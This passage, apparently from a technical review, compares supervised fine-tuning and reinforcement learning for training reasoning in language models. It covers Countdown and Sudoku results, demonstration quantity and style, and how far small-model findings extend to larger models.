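| Countdown, reaching a target number | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

On Countdown, including one wrong turn in the written solutions raised accuracy by about 31 points. A flawless solution, like any flawless demonstration, doesn't show how to recover from an error. But the cross-entropy loss also trains the model to copy the wrong turn, and on the easiest task this only did harm. The Sudoku results jump between 0 and 28.9%, which suggests unstable training, although two other models also did better with five or ten backtracks than with none.

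### How the first stage limits the second

Even if the correctness of the solutions matters little, Ding and colleagues found that their number and difficulty do matter. They fine-tuned models on up to 889,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then trained them with reinforcement learning, and fitted a curve to estimate the score the models would reach with unlimited reinforcement learning.

Adding more solutions raised this ceiling the most, and using harder ones raised it further. SFT alone on the largest set reached 76.9, while the estimated ceilings without a separate SFT stage were 74.3 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 72.7 for LUFFY. Both of these methods used a subset of about 37,000 questions because early tests on the full set had gone badly. The comparison is therefore between practical recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of stage order.

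Misra and colleagues varied whether the written solutions were correct, using simple problems that the model could learn to solve through practice. Ding and colleagues varied how much the model could learn from a far stronger model, and tested it partly on competition problems. These findings are compatible if demonstrations matter most for skills that the learner is unlikely to discover by itself. Go and StarCraft II differed in a similar way. In Go, search could find better moves than people's, while in StarCraft II random exploration found almost nothing.

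The quality of the reward matters as well. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with few questions or unreliable rewards. Under these conditions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned substantially only if its SFT data had included reasoning. SFT on final answers alone was not enough, even after the same amount of additional pre-training. Misra and colleagues gave their models thousands of questions and a reliable checker, the conditions in which the content of the demonstrations should matter least.

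Choosing the model with the best SFT score can also lead to a worse model after reinforcement learning. In CHORD's tests on calling software tools, a short SFT stage gave a score of 34.0 and a longer one 69.8. After reinforcement learning, the model with the short stage scored slightly higher, at 77.2 against 76.1. In mathematics, the longer stage was better both before and after reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues recommend switching to reinforcement learning when the loss on held-out solutions has levelled off or just begun to rise. They found that the lowest value of that loss predicts the final performance ceiling well.

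A weaker demonstrator can be more useful than a stronger one if its style is closer to the learner's. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-R1 with a weaker model whose style was closer, the methods that relied most on imitation could gain more from the weaker model. Training on an unfamiliar style can also lower accuracy at first. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, its accuracy fell, then rose above its starting level, and finally slipped as the model overfitted.

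### From small models to the largest ones

The models in these experiments had between 124 million and 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematics or puzzles with checkable answers. Small models make it possible to train 361 versions of the same system or to trace a bug through several programs. Results from them are good evidence about mechanisms. At any model size, GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer fails, and a broken optimiser makes any baseline look worse.

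These results are much weaker evidence about which recipe is best for the largest models. The advantage of the two-stage order was 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama, although the two models are almost the same size. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, HPT (under the name UPT) did well on the mathematical version of Qwen but worse than plain GRPO on the general one. If changing the model family can affect the results this much, making the model a hundred times larger could too. Misra and colleagues expect larger models to need even less SFT, but they did not test any. Ding and colleagues note that the developers of several large models favour the sequential order, which shows that it works at scale but not that it works better than mixing at that scale.

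The source of the demonstrations also changes. The small models mostly copied DeepSeek-R1 or a program that had the answers, but the developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to copy. They have to use solutions from people, weaker models or the model itself, so a larger share of the demonstrations may be wrong on the hardest questions. If those questions have no checker, reinforcement learning can't be relied on to correct the errors as it did on school arithmetic.
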